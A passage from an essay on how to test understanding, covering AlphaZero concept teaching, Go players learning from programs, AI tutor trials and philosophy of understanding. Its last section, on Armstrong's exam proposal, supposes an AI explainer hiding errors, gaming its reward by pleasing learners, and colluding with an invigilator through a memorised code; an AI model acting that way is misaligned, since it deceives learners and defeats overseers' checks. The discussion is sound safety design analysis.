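The researchers looked for weights that gave positions in the line AlphaZero chose higher scores than positions at the same depth in lines it had searched and rejected. (If a plan works by preventing something, its positions should score lower.) For example, suppose the network described a position with only three numbers, and the chosen line led to 5, 2, 1 while a rejected line led to 3, 2, 4. Weights of 1, 0, 0 would separate the lines by giving them scores of 5 and 3. But many other weights would also separate them, and a difference in a single comparison could be a coincidence. The researchers therefore required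 the same weights to work at every depth and against several rejected lines. Of the weights that met this requirement, they chose those with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

Many of the resulting directions stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To make unfamiliar ideas more likely, the researchers had used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether they could teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the finished one. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped the 27.1% of remaining concepts whose directions they could not reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters'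 games.

The grandmasters saw each concept as a set of puzzles, so nobody had to define it in words. In every puzzle in a set, the same direction in AlphaZero's activations separated its plan from the alternatives.

### What the grandmasters learned

In the first phase, each grandmaster looked for the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

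| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, all four players improved. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 47% of the new puzzles afterwards.

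In one puzzle, from the opening of a game, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it further forward, to a square where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose, but Black's pawn is now one step further forward and can't go back, which leaves a weakness near Black's king.

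The pawn's advance matters several moves later, when in one continuation White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, because players usually count a queen as nine points and the two smaller pieces as six together. Here White comes out ahead because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already knew about provoking a weakness with a bishop, but the researchers thought that combining it with a queen sacrifice whose benefit appears slowly might be new.

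The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, and afterwards solved two of four new ones. In one of these, the right move was again a bishop move that made Black's position a little worse before White began the main plan, this time by tying a rook to defending a pawn. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admit that it may not be obvious what the puzzles have in common.

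The teaching worked less well for other concepts. Before any teaching, a grandmaster working on a puzzle about one of them found AlphaZero's first move but not all the ideas behind it. After the teaching, the same player was given a new puzzle and rejected AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance that gained space instead of winning back lost material. The 2023 version suggests that this concept may be especially difficult or need more examples.

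### How far to trust the chess scores

Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since no player had seen the answers to the new puzzles. But the study had no control group, and the players may have learned something more general, such as to look for strange-looking moves after seeing a dozen solutions full of them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that players at this level already search for unusual ideas all the time.

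A control group could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers ran a similar comparison with the program that served as a student, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen to illustrate the concept. They didn't repeat the comparison with people, who needed a lot of time to do the puzzles.

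Each of the 13 concepts also had only one human learner. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for every set of whole-number changes that fits these results. In the most favourable case, the gain is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is not a very likely explanation, but the result is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

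Finally, an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who chose an equally good alternative got no credit. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played another, so the scores may understate what they learned about these positions. The scores also measure agreement with the teacher, which is safer in chess than in most subjects because AlphaZero's results show how strong it is.

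Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one. They would also like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. In this study, the grandmasters received only examples and had to work out the reasons for themselves. Few other learners could have done this, so we can learn little from the result about how to teach AlphaZero's ideas to an ordinary club player.

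### An experiment with a control group

Ordinary people can learn a strategy from a machine if the strategy is simple enough. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, showed this with 1,155 people and a puzzle that most people get wrong in the same way. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed was worth between −50 and +400 points. They could reach the best links only by taking losses early, which people tend to avoid.

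The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen groups were all human. In the other 15, three of the first eight players were computer programs that had practised on 1,000 networks, while the human players had time to practise on six. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. They watched and copied that player's moves, then tried to solve the same network themselves. Later they solved new networks alone. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

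Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups that started with machines, at least one person in the next generation used the strategy. In nine of those groups, people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone.

Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, practice and general alertness can't explain this difference. The players also had to use the strategy on networks they had never seen. In each generation of the mixed groups, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned accepting losses in written descriptions of their approach, compared with almost nobody in the all-human groups. The researchers did not pass these descriptions on, so each generation had to work out the idea from other people's moves.

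It is less clear whether the players understood why the strategy worked. The networks all rewarded early losses, so a player could do well by following the rule "take the loss first" without knowing where the loss led. Brinkmann and colleagues could have identified these players by adding a few networks in which early losses don't lead to big rewards. Someone looking ahead would notice, but someone following the rule would lose points.

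### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from stronger programs for about ten years, though not in a controlled trial. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Similar programs are now standard in serious study, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, and players use them as teachers and to review their own games.

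Players have improved by the programs' standards. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves from professional games played between 2015 and 2019. They used a program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Before strong programs became publicly available in 2017, the average loss was 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards it fell by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%. Players made fewer large mistakes, and younger players improved more than older ones. Professionals can't use a program during a match, so they must have been playing from what they had learned.

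But the players could have improved by memorising moves. They also chose the moves the program rated highest more often, and they improved most early in the game, where positions repeat most and memorised sequences are most useful. A student who had memorised the answers to the clock questions would also improve most on questions that repeat.

Three further comparisons suggest that players became better at judging positions for themselves, rather than only memorising moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play rose even when players chose a different move from the program's, when they faced new positions later in the game, and when an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line. A memorised sequence doesn't help once the opponent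 leaves it, so the last comparison is the closest these records come to a transfer question.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that the improvement was confined to each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st move to the 140th, players did about as well as before. Positions in the middle of the game are more complicated and less alike, which may make it harder to apply a lesson from one game to another.

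For about a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, Korean players could study its moves but could not question the program, and their play hardly improved. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero appeared. It showed several candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the predicted continuation. The players then began to improve markedly.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's "reasoning processes" and not from its moves alone. That goes a little far, because Leela Zero didn't give reasons in words. But it let players try a different move and see how the estimated chance of winning changed, so they could ask as many "What if?" questions as they liked, and people who understand a subject are supposed to be able to answer such questions. Players had also had longer to think about AlphaGo's games by the time Leela Zero was released, which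 might account for part of the improvement.

To check that the programs were responsible, the researchers looked at Korean men doing compulsory military service, who had little or no access to them. The men's play did not improve. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite chess, treats this as evidence that AI was the driving force. The evidence is useful, but the men could also play at most one tournament a month and had less time for any kind of study, so some of the difference may come from lack of practice.

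In the newest study of Go, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined how complicated a game professionals are willing to play. They treated the groups of stones and contested areas on the board as a network, and used a program to estimate how strongly the fate of each one was tied to the others. Their measure, which they call strategic tension, is high when a single move can affect several fights at once. In professional games, tension rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high, only slightly below the level in Leela Zero's games. It is much higher in tournament games between different programs.

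The title claims more than the data can support. Tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007 but began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Go programs were improving by then but were still much weaker than professionals. High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games have more of it than experts' games, and random moves produce still more. Cerioli and colleagues separate these cases by how players spread their moves across the board. They also find that human players make more mistakes as fights accumulate, even in recent games. Professionals now seem to enter more complicated positions than they used to, but they can't handle them as well as the programs do.

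### Simple models and later decisions

Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025), in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied what an AI model showed people, which the researchers who studied Go could not do. In their laboratory experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with the model's help. Some could see the rules the model used, which differed in complexity, while others saw only its predictions.

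People who could see the rules made better predictions later without the model, especially if the rules used only a few factors. This makes sense, because a person can remember that size and location matter most and apply that to the next house, but can hardly remember and apply dozens of small adjustments.

However, people often give an AI model's advice too little weight, and those who worked with the simple models did so more than those who worked with a hidden or more complicated one. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish learning from an AI model, which improves a person's own decisions, from learning about it, which helps her decide how far to follow its advice. When both kinds of learning were counted, weaker predictors of house prices did best with visible rules of moderate complexity, while stronger predictors, who had less to learn about house prices, did best with a hidden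 model.

An examiner who tested people only while they had the model's help could therefore choose the wrong design. For strong predictors, she would choose the model that gave no explanation. That might suit an estate agency that always has the model available, but she would not know which model had taught people more about house prices.

Whoever runs such a trial also has to decide what people are supposed to understand. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) explained an AI model's decisions on one task, such as estimating the risk of heart disease, and then explained how the importance of each factor changed for a related task, such as estimating the risk of diabetes. This helped people understand the model's decisions on the second task better than two separate explanations did, although it took more mental effort. Someone who can predict what a model will say about diabetes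 understands the model, but whether they also understand diabetes depends on whether the model is right.

### AI tutors in schools and universities

There are many more trials of AI tutors than of programs like AlphaZero, and some are much larger. The tutors teach material that people already understand, so a school mathematics teacher can write the exam, mark it and notice when the tutor is wrong. These trials can show whether an AI system helps students learn, but not whether it could teach them something that no human teacher knows.

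Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one of the clearest trials, published in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways: with their notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of the chatbot designed as a tutor. They then took an exam on the same topics without books or computers. The table compares the chatbot groups with the students who had only notes and textbooks.

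| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Anyone who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were excellent teachers. Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, so they missed the practice the others got. Like the Harvard students who preferred the lecture, they didn't notice that they had learned less.

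The tutor version gave hints and avoided giving away answers, which probably explains why using it did not lower students' exam scores. But teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and advice on common mistakes, so the trial can't show which of these changes mattered. Students solved more than twice as many practice problems with the tutor as they would have without it, but they were no better at solving problems alone.

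Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave very different results. Google DeepMind reported in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, that eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student in the middle of the class above about 60% of it. The company describes this as more than a year of typical progress. Teachers led the sessions, and the students who were already stronger gained most.

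Philip Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, they report small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. The most likely reason is that students seldom used the tutor. If one student in ten uses a tutor and gains 0.3 standard deviations, the average for the whole group rises by 0.03, which is very hard to detect. The trial shows that making the tutor available did little in these schools, but it provides much less evidence about how much the tutor could help a student who used it every day.

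At a US university, access to an AI tutor seems to have harmed students' learning. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. A drop of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 36th. Students may have relied on the tutor as the Turkish students relied on the ordinary chatbot. But final grades measure learning less directly than a supervised exam does, because they can also depend on coursework and on how each instructor marks.

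These trials differed in so many ways that we can't say which difference led to the opposite results. The students in Sierra Leone were younger and used the tutor under a teacher's direction, while the university students used it as part of their courses. The two groups probably also differed in what other help they had, and a student with little other help has more to gain from a tutor. To test whether the teacher's direction matters, a researcher could give the same tutor to similar classes, have teachers lead its use in half of them, and then give all the students the same exam without the tutor.

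## False explanations that solve problems

A learner can pass a test because of a false explanation. For example, a player in the network experiment could have scored well while wrongly believing that the game compensates players for early losses. Would she have understood the game? How could an examiner have found out that her explanation was false?

### Whether understanding has to rest on truths

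Knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. It is less clear whether understanding is factive too. *Better understanding through falsehood* (Rancourt, 2014) separates two things this could mean. The first is that whatever we understand must be so, which is why nobody can understand why rocks float in air. The second is that the beliefs behind our understanding must be true. Someone who understands why boats float relies on beliefs about water, density and pressure, and some of those could be false.

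Philosophers mostly agree that understanding why a single thing happened requires a true explanation. If you blame an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused, you don't understand why your house burned down. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding a whole subject is the same, because it involves so many beliefs that some are probably wrong. Requiring all of them to be true would be too strict. In Rancourt's example, an expert who can explain and experiment on every part of a bat's circulatory system plainly understands it, even though she is mistaken about one minor detail.

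Linda Zagzebski allows much more falsehood than this. Her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the rule that an object falling in a vacuum speeds up by 32 feet per second every second. The rule ignores the pull of everything except the earth, so it isn't strictly true. Zagzebski thinks that, for most purposes, believing it still gives us more understanding than the truth would, because the truth is too complicated for us to use.

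Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, also allows central beliefs to be false. One of her examples is a young child who thinks humans descended from apes. Biologists say humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. The child's belief is false and central to her view of evolution, but she understands evolution better than a child who thinks humans did not evolve. Another example is astronomy. Copernicus thought the earth goes round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers now speak only of how the earth and sun move relative to each other. Elgin argues that we understood the planets better after each of these steps, although nobody had yet reached the exact truth.

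Jonathan Kvanvig takes a middle position, allowing false beliefs about peripheral matters but not about central ones. This fits the bat expert, but it implies that neither Copernicus nor the child understood the subject. The encyclopedia also points out that nobody has explained clearly what makes a belief central, and that on his view a single false central belief would prevent someone from understanding a large subject even if she were right about everything else.

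### Using an idealisation without believing it

Elgin's other main argument concerns idealisations, the deliberate simplifications in scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), Elgin argues that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science uses such distortions to understand its subjects.

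Duncan Pritchard replies that a physicist can use the ideal gas law without believing that it is literally true. She knows that it describes an imaginary gas and uses it to estimate how a real one will behave, so she needn't have any false beliefs. If she took the law literally, she would understand gases less well than her colleagues.

The physicist can't do without belief altogether, though. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, describes someone who invents a coherent story about why a friend is afraid of water. Even if the story later turns out to be true, she didn't understand the friend's fear while she was only imagining the story. The physicist likewise has to believe something about real gases, perhaps that the forces between their molecules make little difference to the pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens similarly thinks idealisations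 help us by showing which factors don't matter to what we want to explain.

Pritchard's reply works for the physicist but not for Copernicus or the child, who believed what they said. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, defends the link between understanding and truth differently, arguing that people can infer true beliefs from false ones. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes can conclude, correctly, that humans and chimpanzees are related. On this view, her understanding consists of the true conclusion. Hannon similarly says that a falsehood can lead to understanding without being part of what we understand.

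Rancourt anticipates a reply of this sort and thinks it misdescribes how people reason. He imagines two students who are equally good at mathematics. One has learned general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The other has learned Newton's older, less accurate theory and believes it is exactly true. When they are asked new questions about how the planets move, the first student spends hours on equations she can't solve, while the second works out several orbits approximately. The second student's answers depend on a false belief, because the reasoning starts from Newton's laws themselves, not from the true but weaker claim that they are nearly right.

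If we measure understanding by the ability to answer new questions, the student with Newton's less accurate theory understands planetary motion better. Rancourt accepts that the student with general relativity would overtake her if he learned enough mathematics, because Newton's theory gives wrong answers to some questions that general relativity gets right. He also thinks that someone who uses Newton's theory understands more if she knows that it is an approximation. An examiner can test for this by asking the learner where she expects her explanation to stop working.

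### A delusion that hangs together

If central beliefs can be false, a well-organised delusion might count as understanding. In Grimm's example, a woman in a coffee shop knocks her table with her knee and her coffee spills, but a shaman thinks it spilled because he had willed it to a few seconds earlier. People have always humoured him, so he has some reason to believe in his powers. He can even answer a "What if?" question, since he thinks the cup would have stayed upright if he had not willed it to spill. He could develop this into a coherent theory of how objects respond to his will.

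Wayne Riggs calls this state "intelligibility", a grasp of order and connection that doesn't require much contact with the truth. Grimm calls it "subjective understanding" and reserves "objective understanding" for people whose picture of the world is also more or less correct. In these terms, the shaman has made sense of events without understanding them.

Zagzebski has more trouble with someone who has coherent delusions, because she explains understanding largely by how consistent a person's beliefs are and how clear they are to that person. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, think coherent delusions are a serious problem for any view that allows understanding without true beliefs. They add that such a view can't explain how people argue about understanding. For example, if you found out that all your friend's books on quantum mechanics were shams,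 you would stop saying that she understood it.

Carter and Gordon group Elgin with Zagzebski on this point, but Elgin has a way to exclude the shaman. She requires understanding to be sensitive to the facts, and accepts a falsehood only if it is "true enough" for the purpose. Copernicus's circles can meet this standard because they are close to the real orbits, but the shaman's theory can't, because nobody's will moves coffee cups. It is hard for her to say how close to the truth a falsehood must be. Kvanvig can exclude the shaman for having a false central belief, but he has to exclude Copernicus for the same reason. Pritchard's defence of idealisations doesn't cover the shaman, because the shaman believes his theory outright.

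Carter and Gordon also discuss Helena, an astronomy student who gets a perfect score in an exam on Ptolemy's system, in which the sun and planets go round the earth. In one version she knows the system is false, and in another she believes it. They conclude that the Helena who believes it doesn't even understand the system, because understanding a false theory includes recognising that it is false. But that would mean Ptolemy didn't understand his own astronomy, which is hard to accept. It seems better to say that both Helenas understand Ptolemy's system and that the one who believes it misunderstands the heavens.

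An examiner who marks the two Helenas' answers against Ptolemy's book can't tell them apart, so she has to ask about the sky as well. Even then, the second Helena will often be right. The shaman's theory also fits everything that happened in the coffee shop. To show that it is false, someone would have to ask him to spill a cup while nobody touches the table.

### A pendulum rule that passes most tests

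Few false explanations are as easy to expose as the shaman's. Physics teachers often tell students that the time a pendulum takes to swing depends only on its length and the strength of gravity. The formula is:

period = 2π√(L/g)

The period is the time for one swing there and back, L is the pendulum's length, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second per second. This rule implies that a wide swing takes exactly as long as a narrow one, which is false.

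The mistake comes from the simplifying assumption that the force pulling the pendulum back is proportional to its angle from the vertical. The force is really proportional to the sine of the angle. At 10 degrees, this makes the pull only 0.5% weaker than the formula assumes, but at 90 degrees it is 36% weaker. A weaker pull takes longer to bring the pendulum back, so the true period is longer than the formula predicts. For fairly small swings, it is longer by a factor of about 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the widest angle in radians. At 10 degrees (0.175 radians), the factor is 1.0019.

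The table gives figures for a one-metre pendulum with a light, stiff rod, ignoring air resistance. For the wider swings, the formula for the factor needs more terms.

| Widest angle from vertical | Period by the rule | True period | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 s | 2.010 s | 0.2% too low |
| 30° | 2.006 s | 2.041 s | 1.7% too low |
| 60° | 2.006 s | 2.153 s | 6.8% too low |
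| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.368 s | 15.3% too low |

Suppose a learner believes the rule holds without exception, and an examiner asks her about pendulums of many lengths, with light and heavy bobs, on the Earth and on the Moon. If they all swing by 10 degrees or less, her answers will be almost perfect. These can be good transfer questions, since the learner may never have thought about a pendulum on the Moon. But asking more of them would only make the examiner surer that the rule works for small swings. The examiner has to ask about a large swing to find the learner's mistake.

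The precision of the test matters too. Someone timing a single swing with a stopwatch would not notice an error of 0.004 seconds. Over a whole day, however, an error of 0.2% adds up to nearly three minutes, which any clock owner would notice. (A clockmaker avoids the problem by keeping the swing small and steady, and adjusting the length until the clock is right.)

### Ptolemy's long success

In the second century, Ptolemy explained the planets' looping paths by proposing that each planet moves round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle surrounding the earth. Astronomers used this system and its descendants for about 1,400 years. Their predictions could be wrong by several degrees, but those that Copernicus published in 1543 were not clearly better. Anyone who compared the two systems only by their predictions of planets' positions had little reason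 to prefer either.

Other questions would have revealed mistakes much earlier. Ptolemy's theory of the moon gives its direction in the sky fairly well, but only by bringing the moon almost twice as close to the earth at some times as at others. The moon should then sometimes look almost twice as wide. Its apparent width actually varies by about 14%, so anyone could have noticed the error without a telescope. The theory's success at predicting the moon's direction was no evidence about its distance.

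Venus provided a better test between the two systems. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus always stays nearer to us than the sun does, so its sunlit side mostly faces away from us and we should never see it nearly full. If Venus goes round the sun, it should look nearly full when it is on the far side of the sun. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it does. This observation was better evidence than centuries of fairly accurate predictions of position, because the two systems predicted different phases.

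Galileo's observation of the phases of Venus didn't show that the earth moves, however. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had already proposed a third system, in which the planets go round the sun while the sun goes round the earth. It predicts the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's system. An examiner who had thought only of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems would have taken the observation as proof of Copernicus's.

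Astronomers could test Copernicus's system against Tycho's by checking whether the nearer stars shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year, as they should if the earth moves. Tycho looked for this shift and found none, but the stars are so far away that his instruments could not have detected it. Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838, and it was less than a thousandth of a degree. Failing to find a predicted effect is evidence against an explanation only if the test was precise enough to detect it.

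### Choosing questions on which rivals disagree

These cases suggest a way to choose questions. The examiner writes down the learner's explanation and at least one rival explanation that fits all the observations so far. She works out what each predicts in a range of situations and keeps those where the predictions differ by more than the likely measurement error. Then she finds out what happens in those situations.

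For example, suppose she times ten swings of the one-metre pendulum, and her timings have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. For swings of 10 degrees, the rule predicts 20.06 seconds and the correct account predicts 20.10. A measurement of exactly 20.10 is only 1.08 times as likely under the correct account as under the rule, so she learns almost nothing from it. For swings of 30 degrees, the predictions are 20.06 and 20.41 seconds, and a measurement of 20.41 is more than 400 times as likely under the correct account. She would need over 80 timings at 10 degrees to get as much evidence as she gets from one at 30.

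She can use the same method with the clock that loses five seconds a day in summer. Suppose the owner had it cleaned and oiled in June. A friend suggests that the oil reduced the friction, so the pendulum now swings wider and each swing takes longer. If the widest angle has grown from 2 degrees to just under 2.7, this would also make the clock lose about five seconds a day. The table compares the predictions.

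| Question | If warmth has lengthened the rod | If oil has widened the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the clock slow in August? | Yes | Yes |
| Will raising the bob correct it? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it keep time if we cool the room to its spring temperature? | Yes | No, it will still lose time |
| Would oiling it in spring have made it slow at once? | No | Yes |

A learner with the wrong explanation would get the first two questions right, and could even repair the clock. Only the last two questions would show which explanation is wrong. Both explanations could also be partly right. If cooling the room corrected only two of the five seconds, the examiner should look for a second cause.

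The learner who believes the pendulum rule would never suggest the friend's explanation, because she thinks the width of the swing makes no difference. If the examiner learned about pendulums from the same explainer, she wouldn't think of it either, and might write a long and varied test in which the rule and the friend's explanation give the same answer to every question.

An examiner can find rivals to an explanation by looking at what it rules out. The claim that a pendulum's period depends only on length and gravity rules out other factors, such as the width of the swing, the weight of the bob and the thickness of the air. For each of these, there is a rival explanation in which that factor matters. The examiner can vary the factors one at a time, pushing each as far as she can, because a small error often grows at the extremes. She doesn't need to know which rival is right to do this.

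But this method finds only rivals built from factors she already knows about, and someone has to invent the others. If light falls as ordinary matter does, Newton's theory implies that the sun's gravity bends starlight passing its edge by about 0.87 seconds of arc. Einstein's theory predicts twice as much. Astronomers measured the bending from photographs taken during a solar eclipse in 1919, and their results favoured Einstein. Before he proposed his theory, they had no particular reason to choose this measurement from the thousands they could have made. Newton's theory had passed nearly every test for two centuries, and the experts who set those tests had learned their physics from it.

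## When the explainer knows more than the examiner

Astronomers before Einstein didn't know which measurement would expose the error in Newton's theory, but Newton wasn't hiding it from them. An AI system that knows more than its examiner could deliberately hide the errors in its explanations. It might know which questions would reveal them, and even if the examiner thought of those questions, she might not know the right answers. How can she test what the system has taught?

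### Armstrong's exam

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a method in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017). He thinks getting true statements from an AI system is fairly easy, at least in principle, because its designers can make it report some property of its model of the world. But a true statement can mislead, as when the system says that a plan will reduce cancer and the plan does so by killing everyone. A true statement can also be incomprehensible, like Armstrong's invented claim that certain ratios of proteins will rise with the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit.

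Armstrong would therefore reward the system when a human learner answers a question correctly. His design uses two AI systems. We can call them the explainer, which teaches the learner, and the invigilator, which puts the question to her. The exam works like this:

1. Both systems start with the same beliefs about a subject.
2. The designers select a vast set of yes-or-no questions that these beliefs leave almost evenly balanced. They include the negation of every question.
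3. The explainer receives new evidence, updates its beliefs and explains to the learner what it now thinks.
4. The designers draw one question at random.
5. The invigilator, which has seen neither the evidence nor the learner, rewords the question so that she can understand it.
6. She answers yes or no, and both systems earn a reward if she is right.

The set of questions has to be vast so that the explainer can't just have the learner memorise the answers. The set can contain a billion questions because the learner has to answer only one. The explainer doesn't know which one will come up, so it has to prepare her for all of them. The designers can make the set so large that even a machine couldn't memorise the answers.

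The invigilator is needed because questions precise enough for a machine are often unreadable for a person. But it also earns a reward when the learner is right, so if it knew the answer, it could tell her. Armstrong prevents this by giving it only the old beliefs, under which "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. It also can't talk to the learner. *Humans as a truth channel*, an earlier version of Armstrong's proposal, explains that the invigilator would otherwise try to extract everything the explainer had told her and work out the answer itself. She would then carry a message between two machines without understanding it.

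The negations stop the explainer from exploiting an unbalanced set of questions. If the answer to 99% of the questions were "no", the explainer could tell the learner to always say "no". When the set includes every question's negation, exactly half the answers are "yes", whatever the evidence turns out to be.

An exam after every conversation would take too long, so Armstrong would hold one at random, perhaps after one conversation in a thousand. If the explainer can't predict which conversations will end in an exam, and earns nothing in other ways, it earns the most by teaching well in all of them. But suppose it also earns 0.001 points whenever a learner says she is satisfied. If a right answer on the exam is worth one point, and better teaching raises her chance of being right from 90% to 98%, the improvement is worth only 0.00008 points per conversation. The explainer would then do better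 to please her, unless the designers made the exam worth far more points.

### A small numerical case

Suppose the explainer has just received ten years of records from a tower clock. Thirty things about the clock and its surroundings each have two possible states (the rod is steel or brass, the window is open or shut, and so on). Each question describes one combination and asks whether the clock would lose time. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, which makes about 2.15 billion questions, counting each question's negation. The records show that the clock would lose time in only 10% of the combinations. The table gives the chance that different learners would answer a random question correctly, where the 98% is an assumption.

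| What the learner does | Without negations | With negations |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "no" | 90% | 50% |
| Knows 1,000 answers by heart and guesses the rest | Just over 50% | Just over 50% |
| Remembers that the clock hardly ever loses time | 90% | 90% |
| Understands how the conditions combine | 98% | 98% |

Including negated questions exposes a learner who always says "no", but not one who remembers that the clock hardly ever loses time. The second learner says "no" when asked whether it would lose time and "yes" when asked whether it would avoid losing time. What she remembers is true, but she doesn't know what makes the clock lose time when it does.

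The exam would separate these two learners better if more questions came from the unusual 10%. When a reader asked how to choose the questions, Armstrong suggested that a third AI system might write them. It would earn a reward for questions that the invigilator considers evenly balanced, that the explainer can answer and that the learner gets wrong. He added that this probably wasn't quite the right reward, because the questions should be hard but not impossible.

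The examiner also learns very little about a single learner from a single question. Someone who understands the clock is only about twice as likely to answer correctly as someone who is guessing. At one exam per thousand conversations, collecting 100 results would take 100,000 conversations. The exam is therefore better suited to training an explainer, or judging it over many learners, than to finding out what one person has understood.

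A more serious limitation is that the explainer's updated beliefs, which the learner is supposed to pick up, also determine which answers count as right. If the explainer has misread the records, a learner who has absorbed its mistake will pass. The chess study had the same weakness because it scored grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero.

### Objections to the exam

One reader of Armstrong's post objected that the questions might miss what matters. New evidence changes an AI system's beliefs about countless things, most of which don't interest us. If the questions cover all these changes evenly, a learner could do well without hearing about the change she would care about most. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem.

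The same reader doubted that designers could often find two systems that differ only by a known piece of evidence. They might use an older copy of the explainer as the invigilator, but it could also lack other things it needs. Armstrong thought this was less of a problem, because the designers would at least know what they were trying to build.

Another objection is that the learner might pass using a code. The explainer could compress its advice into a short string and have her memorise it by picturing a row of objects in an imaginary building, a technique called a memory palace. The invigilator wouldn't have the string, but it could have the code and use it to turn a question about proteins into "Is the third object in your memory palace a warm colour?" She would often answer correctly without knowing anything about proteins.

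Armstrong accepted that this could work if people were able and willing to learn that way. He thought the trick would be fragile, since both systems need to know the exact code. Designers might break it, he thought, by making each system less certain about the other, for example by using an invigilator that another team had built separately. He didn't know whether memorised data would beat something closer to understanding when there were more than a billion questions.

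A third reader asked, more generally, why the learner couldn't use a compressed table of answers. Armstrong replied that the table would have to run on a human mind, and that understanding helps us do that. This reply is reasonable for a subject like the clock, because the easiest way to remember what thirty conditions do is to know how they act on the pendulum. It is weaker for a subject in which a crude rule gets most answers right. An examiner could also look for codes directly by asking the learner to use what she has learned outside the exam, where there is no invigilator to translate.

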